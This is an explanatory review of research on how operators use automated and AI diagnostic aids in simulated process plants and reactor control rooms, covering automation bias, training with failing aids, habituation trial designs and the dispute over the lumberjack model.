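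An earlier experiment on essentially the same task was more favorable to high automation. Manzey and colleagues describe how Lorenz and others compared an aid that recommended a repair with one that carried it out unless the person vetoed it. People with the veto aid spent longer checking its diagnoses and did better by hand after the aid failed completely. This may be because the aid waited a fixed time before acting, so people gained nothing by approving quickly and could use the time to check the readings. Strong practice effects also make the result hard to interpret.

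### Following the wrong diagnosis

Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) ordered the repair for the wrong diagnosis. Thirteen of the 14 students working by hand identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. Manzey and colleagues had expected the more automated aids to mislead more people, but the differences between the groups were far from statistically significant. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

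The 18 students may have followed the wrong advice because they had stopped checking, or they may have looked at the evidence and decided to believe the machine instead. A display that puts the readings in view might help an operator who never opens them, but it would do little for one who sees a contradiction and dismisses it. The researchers could use the logs to tell these cases apart because they had listed, before the experiment, the readings and adjustments needed to check each diagnosis. A student who ordered the repair with items on the list still unopened had not looked at all the evidence.

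By that standard the students were conscientious. While the aid was working properly, they opened on average 93.5% of the necessary readings, and this share did not decline over the two hours. They made less use over time of readings that were relevant but not strictly needed, which was a sensible way to save effort. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 7 had left out part of the check, and the other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong.

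Students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading when the readings did not fit it, while students who missed the error spent the same time per reading as they had when the aid was right. Noticing a contradiction and arguing it away would probably take extra time, so Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed the error had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

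The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 88 engineering students, who all used the executing aid. At the end the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student accepted or rejected it, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened, and how the critical ones compared. Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis, and six of them had not completed the check. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but the flow on their screens was far lower. Only the fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following it.

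Discounting the evidence was therefore rare in this task, although five people are very few to judge from. Poor recall is also an imperfect sign of inattention, because a contradiction is easier to remember if it has just changed someone's mind. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall everything they had checked, which would be expected whether they had paid more attention or found the contradiction more memorable. The three false memories of a normal nitrogen flow are harder to explain by forgetting alone, since they matched what the aid had led the students to expect.

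In the first experiment, 11 of the 18 students whom the aid misled had opened the right displays, so a supervisor who checked only that would have passed them. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found that 74% of the volunteers followed a wrong diagnosis, and about four in five of those had skipped part of the check. Manzey and colleagues report 21% for another AutoCAMS experiment. All the participants were trained engineering students or similar volunteers working on versions of the same simulated plant, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how often people in general would catch an aid's errors.

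### Training with an aid that fails

Telling people that the aid could be wrong did not stop them from following it, so the Berlin psychologists tried letting trainees see it fail. In an early experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, some trainees received false diagnoses during practice while others received only the usual warning. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the plant any more often while the alarm was silent.

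Bahner and colleagues then tested whether people notice a fault that the aid misses. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions, and told all of them that the aid might fail. For half, the aid missed two of the ten faults that occurred in training, and the experimenter made sure afterwards that they knew. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to raise an alarm for the tenth. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault a little later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it), presumably because the warned group had learned from the first miss.

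On the last fault of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Students followed it about equally often whichever training they had received, and both groups had checked only about 60% of the relevant readings on earlier faults. Seeing the alarm fail had taught them to distrust only the alarm. This is a reasonable inference, since an aid can be poor at detecting faults but good at diagnosing them. Exercises with missed alarms will therefore not prepare operators for wrong advice, and operators need to practise with each kind of failure.

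In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, seeing the aid give one wrong diagnosis made students less likely to follow another. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, then 5 or 20 correct ones before a final wrong one. Only 2 of these 44 followed the final diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before (20%). The students who had seen the earlier failure also checked more of the necessary readings (97.4% against 92.0%) without taking measurably longer. The number of correct diagnoses in between had no clear effect.

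The effect on checking outlasted the effect on trust. Students rated their trust in the aid after each half-hour block, and their ratings dropped sharply after the early failure. The ratings rose slowly as the aid kept being right, but never reached those of students who had seen no failure. Throughout this recovery, the students kept checking just as thoroughly. An employer who surveys operators about trust could therefore wrongly conclude that the benefit of such training had worn off.

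This evidence qualifies the claim in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. Exposure to a failure cut the error to less than a quarter of its former rate but did not remove it. It is unclear whether the gain would last, because the longest sessions ran for about two hours and the students met a wrong diagnosis at least once in every 22 faults. An operator, by contrast, might see only correct advice for months after a simulated failure in training.

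### Alarms, procedures and AI advice in a chemical plant

A larger experiment used equipment closer to that of a modern control room. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air and has 80 different alarms. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, along with a few staff of the Politecnico di Torino. Each had an hour of training, then about an hour to deal with three emergencies.

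The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 23. The first, the baseline group, had an unsorted list of alarms and printed procedures. The second had printed procedures and alarms coloured by priority, with red for critical ones. The third had the prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth also had an AI aid, which detected faults early, described their likely consequences, and gave the recovery steps in a shorter form that it adapted to the situation.

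In the easiest emergency, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the volunteer had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the next, the nitrogen supply itself failed, and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, a failed temperature control threatened to overheat the reactor while alarms flooded the screen. The volunteer had to keep the reactor stable for 18 minutes, the time a field operator was expected to need to fix the cooling.

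Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared the groups using the simulator's records for 87 of the volunteers. Colouring the alarms by priority helped most in the alarm flood. There, significantly fewer people let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm, and those who lost control did so later. The colours made little difference in the two easier emergencies. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen made people respond faster in the easiest emergency and changed little else.

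The AI aid had much larger effects, but only in the two easier emergencies. Volunteers who had it reacted and recovered faster, and fewer alarms went off. In the second emergency they also set the controls more accurately, and the consequences for the tank were less serious. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that people with the AI acknowledged more alarms. The AI did not significantly change how often people failed outright in any emergency, so it seems to have sped up recovery for people who would probably have recovered anyway.

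In the two tank emergencies, the measure called overall performance ranks people by how fast they recovered, so a better score on it adds nothing to the result for recovery time. The paper also makes nearly a hundred comparisons, of which about five would be significant at the usual 5% level even if the groups did not differ. Its results for the AI's speed are too strong to be due to chance, but the results for on-screen procedures might be. Because the AI detected faults early, the experiment cannot separate the value of its advice from that of an earlier warning, and a better alarm might have produced part of the gain.

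The researchers also set out to measure workload and situation awareness, which the volunteers rated in a questionnaire after each emergency. During the emergency, an observer asked them which alarm mattered most, why it had gone off and what they expected to happen next. Some found these questions intrusive when they were short of time. *Lessons Learnt* reports no scores by group, and the behavioural records are a poor substitute. Amazu and colleagues treat acknowledging many alarms as a possible sign that someone cannot pick out the critical one, but when the group with prioritised alarms acknowledged more, they treat it as a sign of good alarm management. Observers had the impression that the baseline group opened more displays than necessary, but the simulator's records show no significant difference.

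Observers also saw that several volunteers did not notice the AI's suggestions at first. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had too little time to follow a procedure in full. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted and gave up on the AI. Amazu and colleagues conclude that operators should rely on their own judgement first and choose when to see the AI's advice. That might protect them from wrong advice, but it would also lose some of the speed that was the AI's main benefit.

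The experiment cannot show whether volunteers would catch wrong advice from the AI, because none of the three emergencies included any. It therefore gives no catch rate and no evidence about complacency or automation bias. If every volunteer had followed the AI without checking the plant, their results might have been even better. Observers did see people neglect sound advice, which is relevant to the wrong-override rate, although a volunteer who ignores the AI and follows the correct procedure has not made an error.

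### Whether the pair beats its better member

The Turin experiment also had no condition in which the AI ran the plant by itself. People did better with the AI than without it, but the experiment can't show whether they added anything to the AI. That requires comparing the pair with both the person alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and others used this comparison and found that combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

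The AutoCAMS experiment allows a rough comparison of students working with an aid, students working by hand, and the aid alone. Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and one wrong one, an error rate of 5.3%. Students rejected the wrong diagnosis 57% of the time and almost never replaced a correct one with a wrong one. If everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis went on to find the true fault, the error rate for student and aid together was about 0.053 × 0.43, or 2.3%. Students working by hand got about 9% of the ordinary faults wrong at the first attempt. By this estimate, the pair made fewer errors than either the student or the aid alone, even though the aid misled nearly half the students when it was wrong.

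This happened because students could check a diagnosis far more reliably than they could produce one. They could see whether a few readings fitted it, and a correct diagnosis gave them no reason to change it. If they had caught the aid's errors at the same rate, students with the aid would have done better than students working alone as long as the aid was wrong on fewer than about one fault in five. In real plants the readings are often ambiguous, and operators will sometimes reject good advice for what seem like good reasons. An operator with the aid can then easily do worse than the aid alone.

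Average results can also hide large losses on particular cases. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers describe their study of 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, who each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. Participants rated how worried they were about each patient, sometimes with an AI prediction of an emergency on the screen. With the most accurate predictions, they were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases than without the AI. With the most misleading ones, they were 96% to 120% worse, so they had more or less lost the ability to tell the two apart. Some of the misleading predictions were about patients whom nurses without the AI judged easily.

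The nurses were reviewing records, not controlling a plant, and the researchers are developing software for the testing method they recommend. But the pattern is the same as in AutoCAMS, where 93% of students found the true fault by themselves and only 57% rejected the aid's false one. In both studies, people kept much less of their own skill than a designer would hope for on the cases where the machine was weak. If such cases are rare enough, an average over all cases favours the human-machine pair, so tests for a plant where one such case could destroy a reactor need to measure them separately.

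### What a single session can miss

These experiments lasted hours, but operators will use an aid for years. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) examine, mainly in medicine, how the effect of an algorithm's advice changes as people get used to it. They found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such advice addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

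Their analysis splits the effect of an AI adviser into an immediate effect and a habituation effect. Suppose a company tests an adviser on its operators for six months. In the sixth month, operators who have never had it make the right decision 90% of the time, those who get it for the first time that month are right 95% of the time, and those who have had it from the start are right 93% of the time. The immediate effect is a gain of 5 percentage points, and the habituation effect, the difference between long-term and first-time users, is a loss of 2 points. The overall effect is the sum of the two, a gain of 3 points, but a trial with one session would measure only the 5-point immediate gain.

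To test whether AI makes people lose skills, Wang and Baiocchi propose comparing operators who have lost the AI with operators who never had it. A further group could have the AI for five months and lose it in the sixth. If they are then right only 86% of the time, 4 points below operators who never had the AI, the skilling effect is minus 4 points. All the numbers here are invented to illustrate how an aid can help on its first day, help less later, and leave its users less accurate without it than if they had never had it.

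Wang and Baiocchi recommend measuring these effects with a stepped double wedge design. Some people have the AI throughout, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some begin with it and lose it at different times. At each point, the researcher can compare new users, long-term users, people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it. The AutoCAMS experiment had part of this structure, with one group that always worked by hand and three that lost their aids in the last block. Because all three had started using their aids at the same time, no one was new to the aid in the fourth block, so the researchers could not separate the effects of getting used to the aid from those of fatigue or practice.

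Many trials use a simpler design that decides at random, for each decision, whether the person sees the AI's advice. This can mislead because the same people make both kinds of decision, and so never get as used to the AI as they would if they had it all the time. Wang and Baiocchi work out the size of the error for a model in which people agree with the AI more often the more they have used it. Let p be the share of decisions with advice, e the AI's error rate, and β the rise in the rate of agreement between a new user and a fully habituated one. In a long trial, the estimated effect on accuracy is off by

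−(1 − p) × (1 − 2e) × β

If the AI advises on half the decisions and is wrong 10% of the time, and β is 0.2, the trial understates the benefit by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points.

Growing deference counts as a benefit in this model because the model covers yes-or-no decisions and assumes that people agree with the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong (c = q in the notation for the pair's error). Such people improve on the AI only if it is wrong more than half the time, so otherwise the pair does better when they override it less. Skilled operators should be better than this at telling good advice from bad. In another of the models, people learn to do so, and the simple trial again understates the long-run benefit. In a third, people see the AI make mistakes and gradually stop listening to it, and the trial overstates the benefit.

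A six-period trial using the recommended design needs 12 different schedules, and so at least 12 people, with far more needed for precise results. In the simulations of growing deference, the double wedge estimated the overall effect more accurately than the simple trial only with more than about 175 people when β was 0.2, and more than about 3,700 when it was 0.05. The calculation also assumes that people do not influence one another, but operators share a room and talk about the software. Wang and Baiocchi suggest giving everyone at a site the same schedule in such cases, though a company would then need many similar plants.

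Even a trial of that size would measure average outcomes, but complacency concerns rare errors. If an AI errs once in a thousand decisions, 50 operators who each make 200 decisions with it will meet about ten errors in total. That is too few to tell whether operators catch 30% or 60% of the errors, or whether that rate falls from month to month. Researchers can plant extra errors, as the Berlin group did, but for a dangerous plant they can do so safely only on a simulator, where operators expect things to go wrong.

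## Nuclear operators in simulators, and the dispute over laboratory findings

The Berlin students learned to run a small simulated plant in a single session, whereas licensed reactor operators train for years, work in crews and follow written procedures in emergencies. Since 2018, researchers have disputed whether findings about students also hold for operators. Most of the dispute concerns the lumberjack model, the claim that more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. The model is named after a saying about trees: the higher they are, the harder they fall.

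### Pooling 18 experiments

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the model in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Six years earlier, three of the four had tested it with Huiyang Li in a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 18 experiments comparing at least two degrees of automation, in fields such as process control and aviation.

The experiments measured different things, such as the time people took to find a fault or the accuracy of their decisions, so the researchers converted everything to ranks. They gave working by hand rank 0 and ranked the automated conditions from 1 upwards by degree of automation. They then ranked the results in the same way. If two conditions differed significantly, the better one got the higher rank, and otherwise they tied.

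A rank correlation measures how far two orderings agree. The one used here, Kendall's tau, compares every pair of conditions in an experiment. If the more automated condition of a pair also has the better result, the pair agrees, and if it has the worse result, the pair disagrees. Then

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / √(pairs not tied on automation × pairs not tied on results)

The value is +1 if more automation always goes with better results, −1 if it always goes with worse ones, and 0 if there is no tendency either way.

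For example, the diagnosing, recommending and executing aids in the AutoCAMS experiment had ranks 1, 2 and 3. In the last block, after the researchers took the aids away, students who had used the diagnosing or the recommending aid did about equally well by hand, and students who had used the executing aid did worse. One pair of aids is therefore tied on results, and in the other two pairs the aid with the higher rank number has the worse result, so τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.816, as in the meta-analysis.

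The researchers averaged these values over all the experiments that had measured a given outcome:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

All four averages are in the direction the model predicts. More automation went with better routine performance and less workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer manual control after a breakdown.

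The benefit in routine work is well supported, but the evidence for the costs is much weaker. The p-values are one-tailed, meaning that they count only chance results in the expected direction, and a two-tailed test would double them. The workload figure also seems to be a mistake, because the meta-analysis gives a t-value of −1.284 for 12 experiments, which corresponds to a one-tailed p of about 0.11. The researchers also defined situation awareness broadly, counting following wrong advice as a loss of awareness even if nobody had tested what the person knew.

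Tau also shows only the order of the results. An experiment in which automation made people slightly worse at manual control can have the same tau as one in which it left them incapable of it. Small experiments pull the average towards zero because they seldom find significant differences and so produce ties. The figure of −0.337 is therefore evidence that manual control tends to get worse, but a designer can't use it to estimate how much.

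### The step from analysis to advice

Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also chose an action. In a control room, this is the difference between an AI that monitors and warns and one that also gives advice. In these six experiments, the average correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with return-to-manual performance fell to −0.90.

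The researchers' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of what the system is doing, much as people better remember words they have produced themselves. They concluded that no medium degree of automation gives the benefits without the drawbacks. They advised that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if manual control after a breakdown is a serious concern.

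The figure of −0.90, however, appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, the ones that measured return-to-manual performance. Their values were −0.816 and −1, and both came from the Berlin group and used students. In one of them, the AutoCAMS experiment, manual control suffered only if the aid had also carried out the actions, which suggests that the danger lies in letting the aid act. The evidence for a sharp boundary between analysis and advice is therefore weaker than the correlation implies, although following advice may still do harm in other ways, such as automation bias.

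### Who took part

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, draw on about twenty years of simulator studies in which models of this kind seldom predicted what operators did. In their 2018 paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. One tested military staff on a drone task outside their expertise, and another tested serving personnel on an imagined future task that only partly matched their experience. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots.

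In those four experiments, the correlations with routine performance were −0.816, 0, 0 and 1, so more automation helped in one, hurt in another and made no significant difference in two. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the meta-analysis might support predictions about simple tasks but not about complex workplaces.

The four experiments are weak evidence against the model, too. One of the two military experiments had six participants and the other had three for each degree of automation, so ties were likely. Only the experiment with controllers seems to have measured performance after the automation failed. The meta-analysis found that experience did not change the results, but a comparison with four small and very different experiments could hardly have detected an effect. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence on whether the model applies to professionals.

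### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tried to fill this gap using an experiment at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme based in Norway. Licensed reactor operators worked on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant rather than a single task. In their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning date the experiment to 2002 and describe their own part as reanalysing and reinterpreting it.

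Eight crews of three operators worked with a computerised procedure system, which helps a crew follow the plant's written procedures. Each crew ran four versions of a scenario, one by hand and three with increasing degrees of automation. The researchers randomly assigned a degree of automation to each version.

Each version began with a roughly half-hour test of the pressure relief system. Sixteen small pilot valves opened and closed, and the crew checked that every relief valve had closed again. One pilot valve failed, leaving its relief valve stuck open, and the automation could not move to the next step of the procedure. The correct response was to shut a separate block valve on the same line.

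A disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a pump that cools the condenser, then brought the relief system into use. Unless the crew shut the block valve quickly, the open relief valve let coolant escape and the temperature fall fast. Later the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves again and exposed the same fault. The stuck valve and the disturbance varied by version.

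The lumberjack model predicts that crews with more automation will have less work but cope worse with the fault. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant effect of automation on response time, task performance or workload. Situation awareness improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the model predicts.

They measured situation awareness with a questionnaire developed at Halden. After each scenario, operators rated from 1 to 6 how important certain process parameters, such as pressures and levels, had been in how events unfolded. The researchers reduced the ratings to important or unimportant and counted how often they matched the judgement of process experts.

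The operators themselves, however, rated their cooperation with the automation as worse when there was more of it, and they reported more difficulties from being out of the loop.

The slides give enough statistics to compare these effects. The share of the variation that the degree of automation accounts for, once stable differences between people are removed, is

d₁ × F / (d₁ × F + d₂)

where F is the test statistic and d₁ and d₂ are its degrees of freedom, here 3 and 63. For cooperation with the automation, F was 14.69 and the share is 41%. For out-of-the-loop difficulties, F was 5.12 and the share is 20%. For situation awareness, F was 2.68, which gives 11%. Jamieson and Skraaning quote 30% for situation awareness, but that figure comes from a narrower test for a straight-line trend. On the same scale, the gain in awareness was the smallest of the three effects, and it only just reached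 significance (p = 0.05, or 0.01 for the trend).

The 63 degrees of freedom match an analysis of 22 individuals who each worked at four degrees of automation, which suggests that the unit of analysis was the operator, not the crew. The three people in a crew see the same events and talk about them, so their answers are not independent, and an analysis that ignores this overstates the certainty of its results. This problem weakens the finding on awareness, which was already marginal, more than it weakens the operators' complaints.

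### Whether it was a proper test

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. Jamieson and Skraaning answered them the same year in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), stood by their conclusions, and have continued the argument since.

The most important objection is that only a valve broke in the Halden experiment, while the procedure system itself kept working and gave no wrong advice. Wickens and colleagues would expect more automation to help a crew deal with a broken valve, or at least not to hinder it, so the result does not surprise them. A proper test would make the procedure system crash, recommend a wrong step or fail to report the state of the valves.

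Jamieson and Skraaning think this is too narrow, because software in a real plant depends on valves and sensors that can fail. The stuck valve did stop the automation from continuing and force the crew to take over, which is a realistic example of what operators will face. But the experimenters designed the first half-hour so that the crew could see the fault, and the software gave them no false information. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how well a crew takes over when the automation reaches its limits. It provides none about complacency or automation bias, in which the operator does not know that the software is wrong.

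The crews also faced a stuck relief valve in every version. In the Berlin experiments, a single failure made students more alert to the next one of the same kind, and the crews may have learned in the same way. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the solution was far from obvious: some crews never found the block valve, and others found it late or were slow to use it in the next version. This shows that the task was not too easy to reveal differences, but crews who expected trouble with a relief valve would still not have been surprised by it.

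Wickens and colleagues also doubted whether eight crews were enough. If the difference in a crew's response time between two degrees of automation varies from crew to crew with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, an experiment with eight crews has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it averages about 70 seconds. A much shorter delay could matter in an emergency.

In response, Jamieson and Skraaning added comparable data from two more scenarios. They still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70), and they estimated that the enlarged analysis had a power of 0.94, or a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This largely answers the objection for large effects. In the example, averaging over three scenarios might cut the detectable difference from 70 seconds to about 40, if most of the variation comes from chance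 events within a scenario. Smaller effects are still possible. A high p-value also doesn't measure how strongly the data support "no effect". A confidence interval in seconds would show which delays the data rule out, and a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data, would show how strongly the data favour one over the other.

The critics have the better case on situation awareness. Knowing that the state of a valve matters is different from knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning defend their questionnaire as a way to avoid stopping the simulation to quiz the operators. They developed it from an eye-tracking measure that agreed moderately well with an established test in two studies, with correlations of about 0.5 in magnitude. But that agreement supports the eye-tracking measure rather than the questionnaire. Crews also answer the questionnaire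 at the end, when they may have worked out things they did not know during the emergency.

Wickens and colleagues also suspect that the questionnaire partly measures general knowledge of the plant. General knowledge can't explain the trend, though, because the same operators worked at all four degrees of automation. The automation probably did help them identify the parameters that mattered, perhaps only because the procedure system drew attention to them. That would be a benefit, but it doesn't show whether operators better understood the plant's current state when they had to act.

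Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight to the operators' complaints, which they thought might reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation. They may be right, and self-reports are often a poor guide to performance. But experienced operators may notice that a setup leaves them little spare capacity before their results get worse, and these scenarios may not have been demanding enough to show this. The complaints were the largest effects in the slides, so they are a reason to test the same software under heavier demands.

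The last objection is that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not test the trade-off that gives the model its name. An earlier experiment on procedure automation, at the French electricity company EDF, did measure it. More automated procedures made routine work significantly more efficient, but the degree of automation had no effect on performance after a failure, situation awareness or workload. Judging by its statistics, the experiment had only about six participants, who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. One slide describes them as mostly engineers and another as licensed operators. With so few people, the experiment could have missed real effects, so only the gain in routine work is informative.

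Jamieson and Skraaning thus showed that a drawback the model's supporters treat as general did not appear in one realistic setting with professional crews, though this does not prove that it is absent. The two sides also disagree about what would refute the model. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a universal prediction, so a few well-run experiments without the effect count heavily against it. Its defenders read it as a claim that more automation makes trouble more likely, which is compatible with a handful of null results. The weaker claim is harder to refute but less useful to an engineer who has to choose a degree of automation for a particular plant.

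### Ranking the automation of a whole plant

Both sides assume that researchers can tell which of two systems is more automated. This is easy in a laboratory, where the experimenter builds both systems. In a 1998 simulator study, Halden researchers had two process experts and a nuclear engineer classify how automated each of six realistic scenarios was. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce these judgements from the technical records. They counted the plant's controllers, protection systems, automatic sequences and the actions that operators took over by hand, and measured how long each was active.

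Different ways of adding these up gave different rankings, and almost any classification was possible, but none matched what the experts had said. Jamieson and Skraaning took this as a sign that the level of automation may not correspond to anything in a working plant, where the amount of automation depends on what is happening. A milder reading is that experts judge something that a count of devices misses, such as which automatic actions mattered. Either way, a manager cannot look up a plant's degree of automation and use it to predict how much skill or awareness operators will lose.

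A 2009 Halden study went beyond procedures and tested automation that took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power and watched for routine deviations. The operators had not worked with such a system before and had to help it when something failed. The researchers searched the records for signs that crews had fallen out of the loop, such as poor awareness scores, poor performance and the judgement of a process expert watching the crew. They compared 17 probable cases with 127 in which the crew was in the loop, and process experts then examined the 17 closely. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

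That study was exploratory, and the researchers varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty at the same time. It had no comparison at a lower degree of automation, so it can't show whether the automation made lapses more or less common. Its results do make it unlikely that highly automated operation quickly and regularly leaves trained crews helpless, at least in a simulator, where they know something will go wrong.

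### Three kinds of automation failure

The argument over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to propose a classification of failures in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), so that experimenters would be clear about which kind of failure they were testing. They revised the classification after other researchers commented on it.

An elementary failure occurs in the automation itself, such as a loss of power or a programming error. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed, but something it depends on goes wrong or conditions move outside those it was built for, as when a stuck level sensor makes a controller overfill a tank. In an interaction breakdown, the software is poorly suited to its users, for instance because it switches to a different mode of operation without making this clear. Skraaning and Jamieson separately list slips and misunderstandings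 by people and organisations, and trace most of these to causes such as poor training, fatigue or bad interfaces.

Systemic failures have caused some of the worst accidents in aviation. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, bad data reached an automatic system with a great deal of authority over the aircraft. On Air Transat Flight 236, an automatic system hid a component's failure by compensating for it, the problem Bainbridge had described in process plants. Experiments seldom include such cases. Two other researchers sorted 93 failure events from studies of automated driving into the new classes and found only two studies with a systemic failure.

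Some of the classes overlap. Hidden logic can count as a systemic failure or an interaction breakdown, depending on whether the designers intended it. Critics have also pointed out the lack of evidence that people respond differently to each class. The Berlin training experiment gives some reason to think they do, since practice with missed alarms did not help students notice wrong diagnoses. But it compared two failures of a single aid, and both would probably count as elementary. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that their classes still need testing, and have been running simulator experiments at Halden to see whether systemic failures cause trouble for reactor crews.

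For a plant, the classification matters most for estimating the catch rate. Suppose operators catch 90% of complete breakdowns, because a blank screen is hard to miss, but only 30% of the cases in which the software acts sensibly on a false reading. If a test includes only breakdowns, the plant will expect a catch rate of 90%. If four in five real failures come from false readings, the true rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%. A simulator test therefore needs to use roughly the mix of failures that the plant will have, or report results separately for each kind.

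### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If operators lose track of automation because its work is hidden, an obvious remedy is to display what the automation is doing and why, which researchers call automation transparency. One common scheme first shows the software's goal, then adds the reasons for its actions, and finally adds the predicted outcome and how certain that prediction is. For a controller on a storage tank, the three layers might show the target level, the reading that triggered the opening of a valve, and the level predicted in ten minutes.

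Reviews of mostly laboratory experiments have found that automation transparency can improve situation awareness and help people recover from failures. Among reactor operators, the results depend on the kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found the expected benefits when displays showed what automatic devices were doing to individual components. The benefits did not appear in their third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure. They advise caution about relying on transparency when software acts more like an agent than a device.

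This is a limitation for current AI systems, which are more like the procedure software than a valve controller. The difference may arise because an operator can see the state of a valve controller at a glance, but has to read and think to follow the reasons behind a sequence of actions. If the display takes as much effort to follow as the procedure itself, a busy crew may have no time for it.

Crews need to understand the automation, and Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) add in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the US Department of Energy, that after a failure a plant's owner and its regulator must be able to trace what the software did. A detailed record works well for investigators, who can study it for weeks, but it won't help an operator who has two minutes.

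Displaying an aid's confidence has also proved disappointing. In one experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, published in 2025, participants judged possible collisions using an aid that showed a confidence estimate beside each recommendation. The estimates brought no benefit. Participants followed the aid less often on harder problems, where one might expect them to need it more, because it was less reliable there and they trusted it less. Trust and compliance were only weakly related, so a display that changes how much operators trust the software may not change what they do.

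### From novices to operators

These studies can't easily show how professionals differ from students, because almost everything else differed too. Reactor operators at Halden worked in crews on a complicated plant, with procedures they knew, in scenarios lasting well over half an hour, while the Berlin students worked alone on a plant with five variables. If the operators were less affected by automation, the reason could be their training, a colleague who noticed something, or a failure that happened to be easy to see.

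Professionals do fall out of the loop, so the problem is not an artefact of testing students. In a list of 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% involved crews who had lost situation awareness or were out of the loop. The list contains only cases that went wrong, so it cannot show whether such lapses become more frequent as automation increases.

It is also a mistake to apply numbers measured in students to operators. Specialists writing about nuclear regulation agree with Jamieson and Skraaning that simple multitasking experiments in the laboratory generally do not predict performance in complex process control. But a mechanism found in students can also occur in operators. Some Berlin students looked at a reading without taking it in, and operators in any control room may do the same. Only tests with the operators concerned can show how often they do.

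The cleanest way to compare novices with operators is to give both groups the same tasks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this with control room tasks, testing novices and then formerly licensed operators. If both groups find the same tasks hardest, a regulator can use novices, who are cheaper and easier to recruit, to decide which tasks deserve a closer look. Error rates would still have to come from operators, because two groups can rank the tasks in the same order and make very different numbers of mistakes.

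Extending that comparison to the lumberjack model would require an experiment in which novices and operators use the same software at several degrees of automation, and the software fails without warning. The failures would have to include wrong advice and false readings as well as breakdowns. Each participant could face only one or two failures before starting to expect them, so the experiment would need far more than eight crews, and licensed crews are scarce. Retired operators are easier to find, but they may have lost some of the skill the comparison is meant to measure.

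## Rail signallers and automatic route setting

The reactor crews at Halden worked in a simulator, but rail signallers in Britain have worked since about 1989 with software that routes real trains. *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems* (Balfe, 2010), a doctoral thesis, describes how they use it. Balfe wrote the thesis while based at Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's tracks.

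### Setting routes from the timetable

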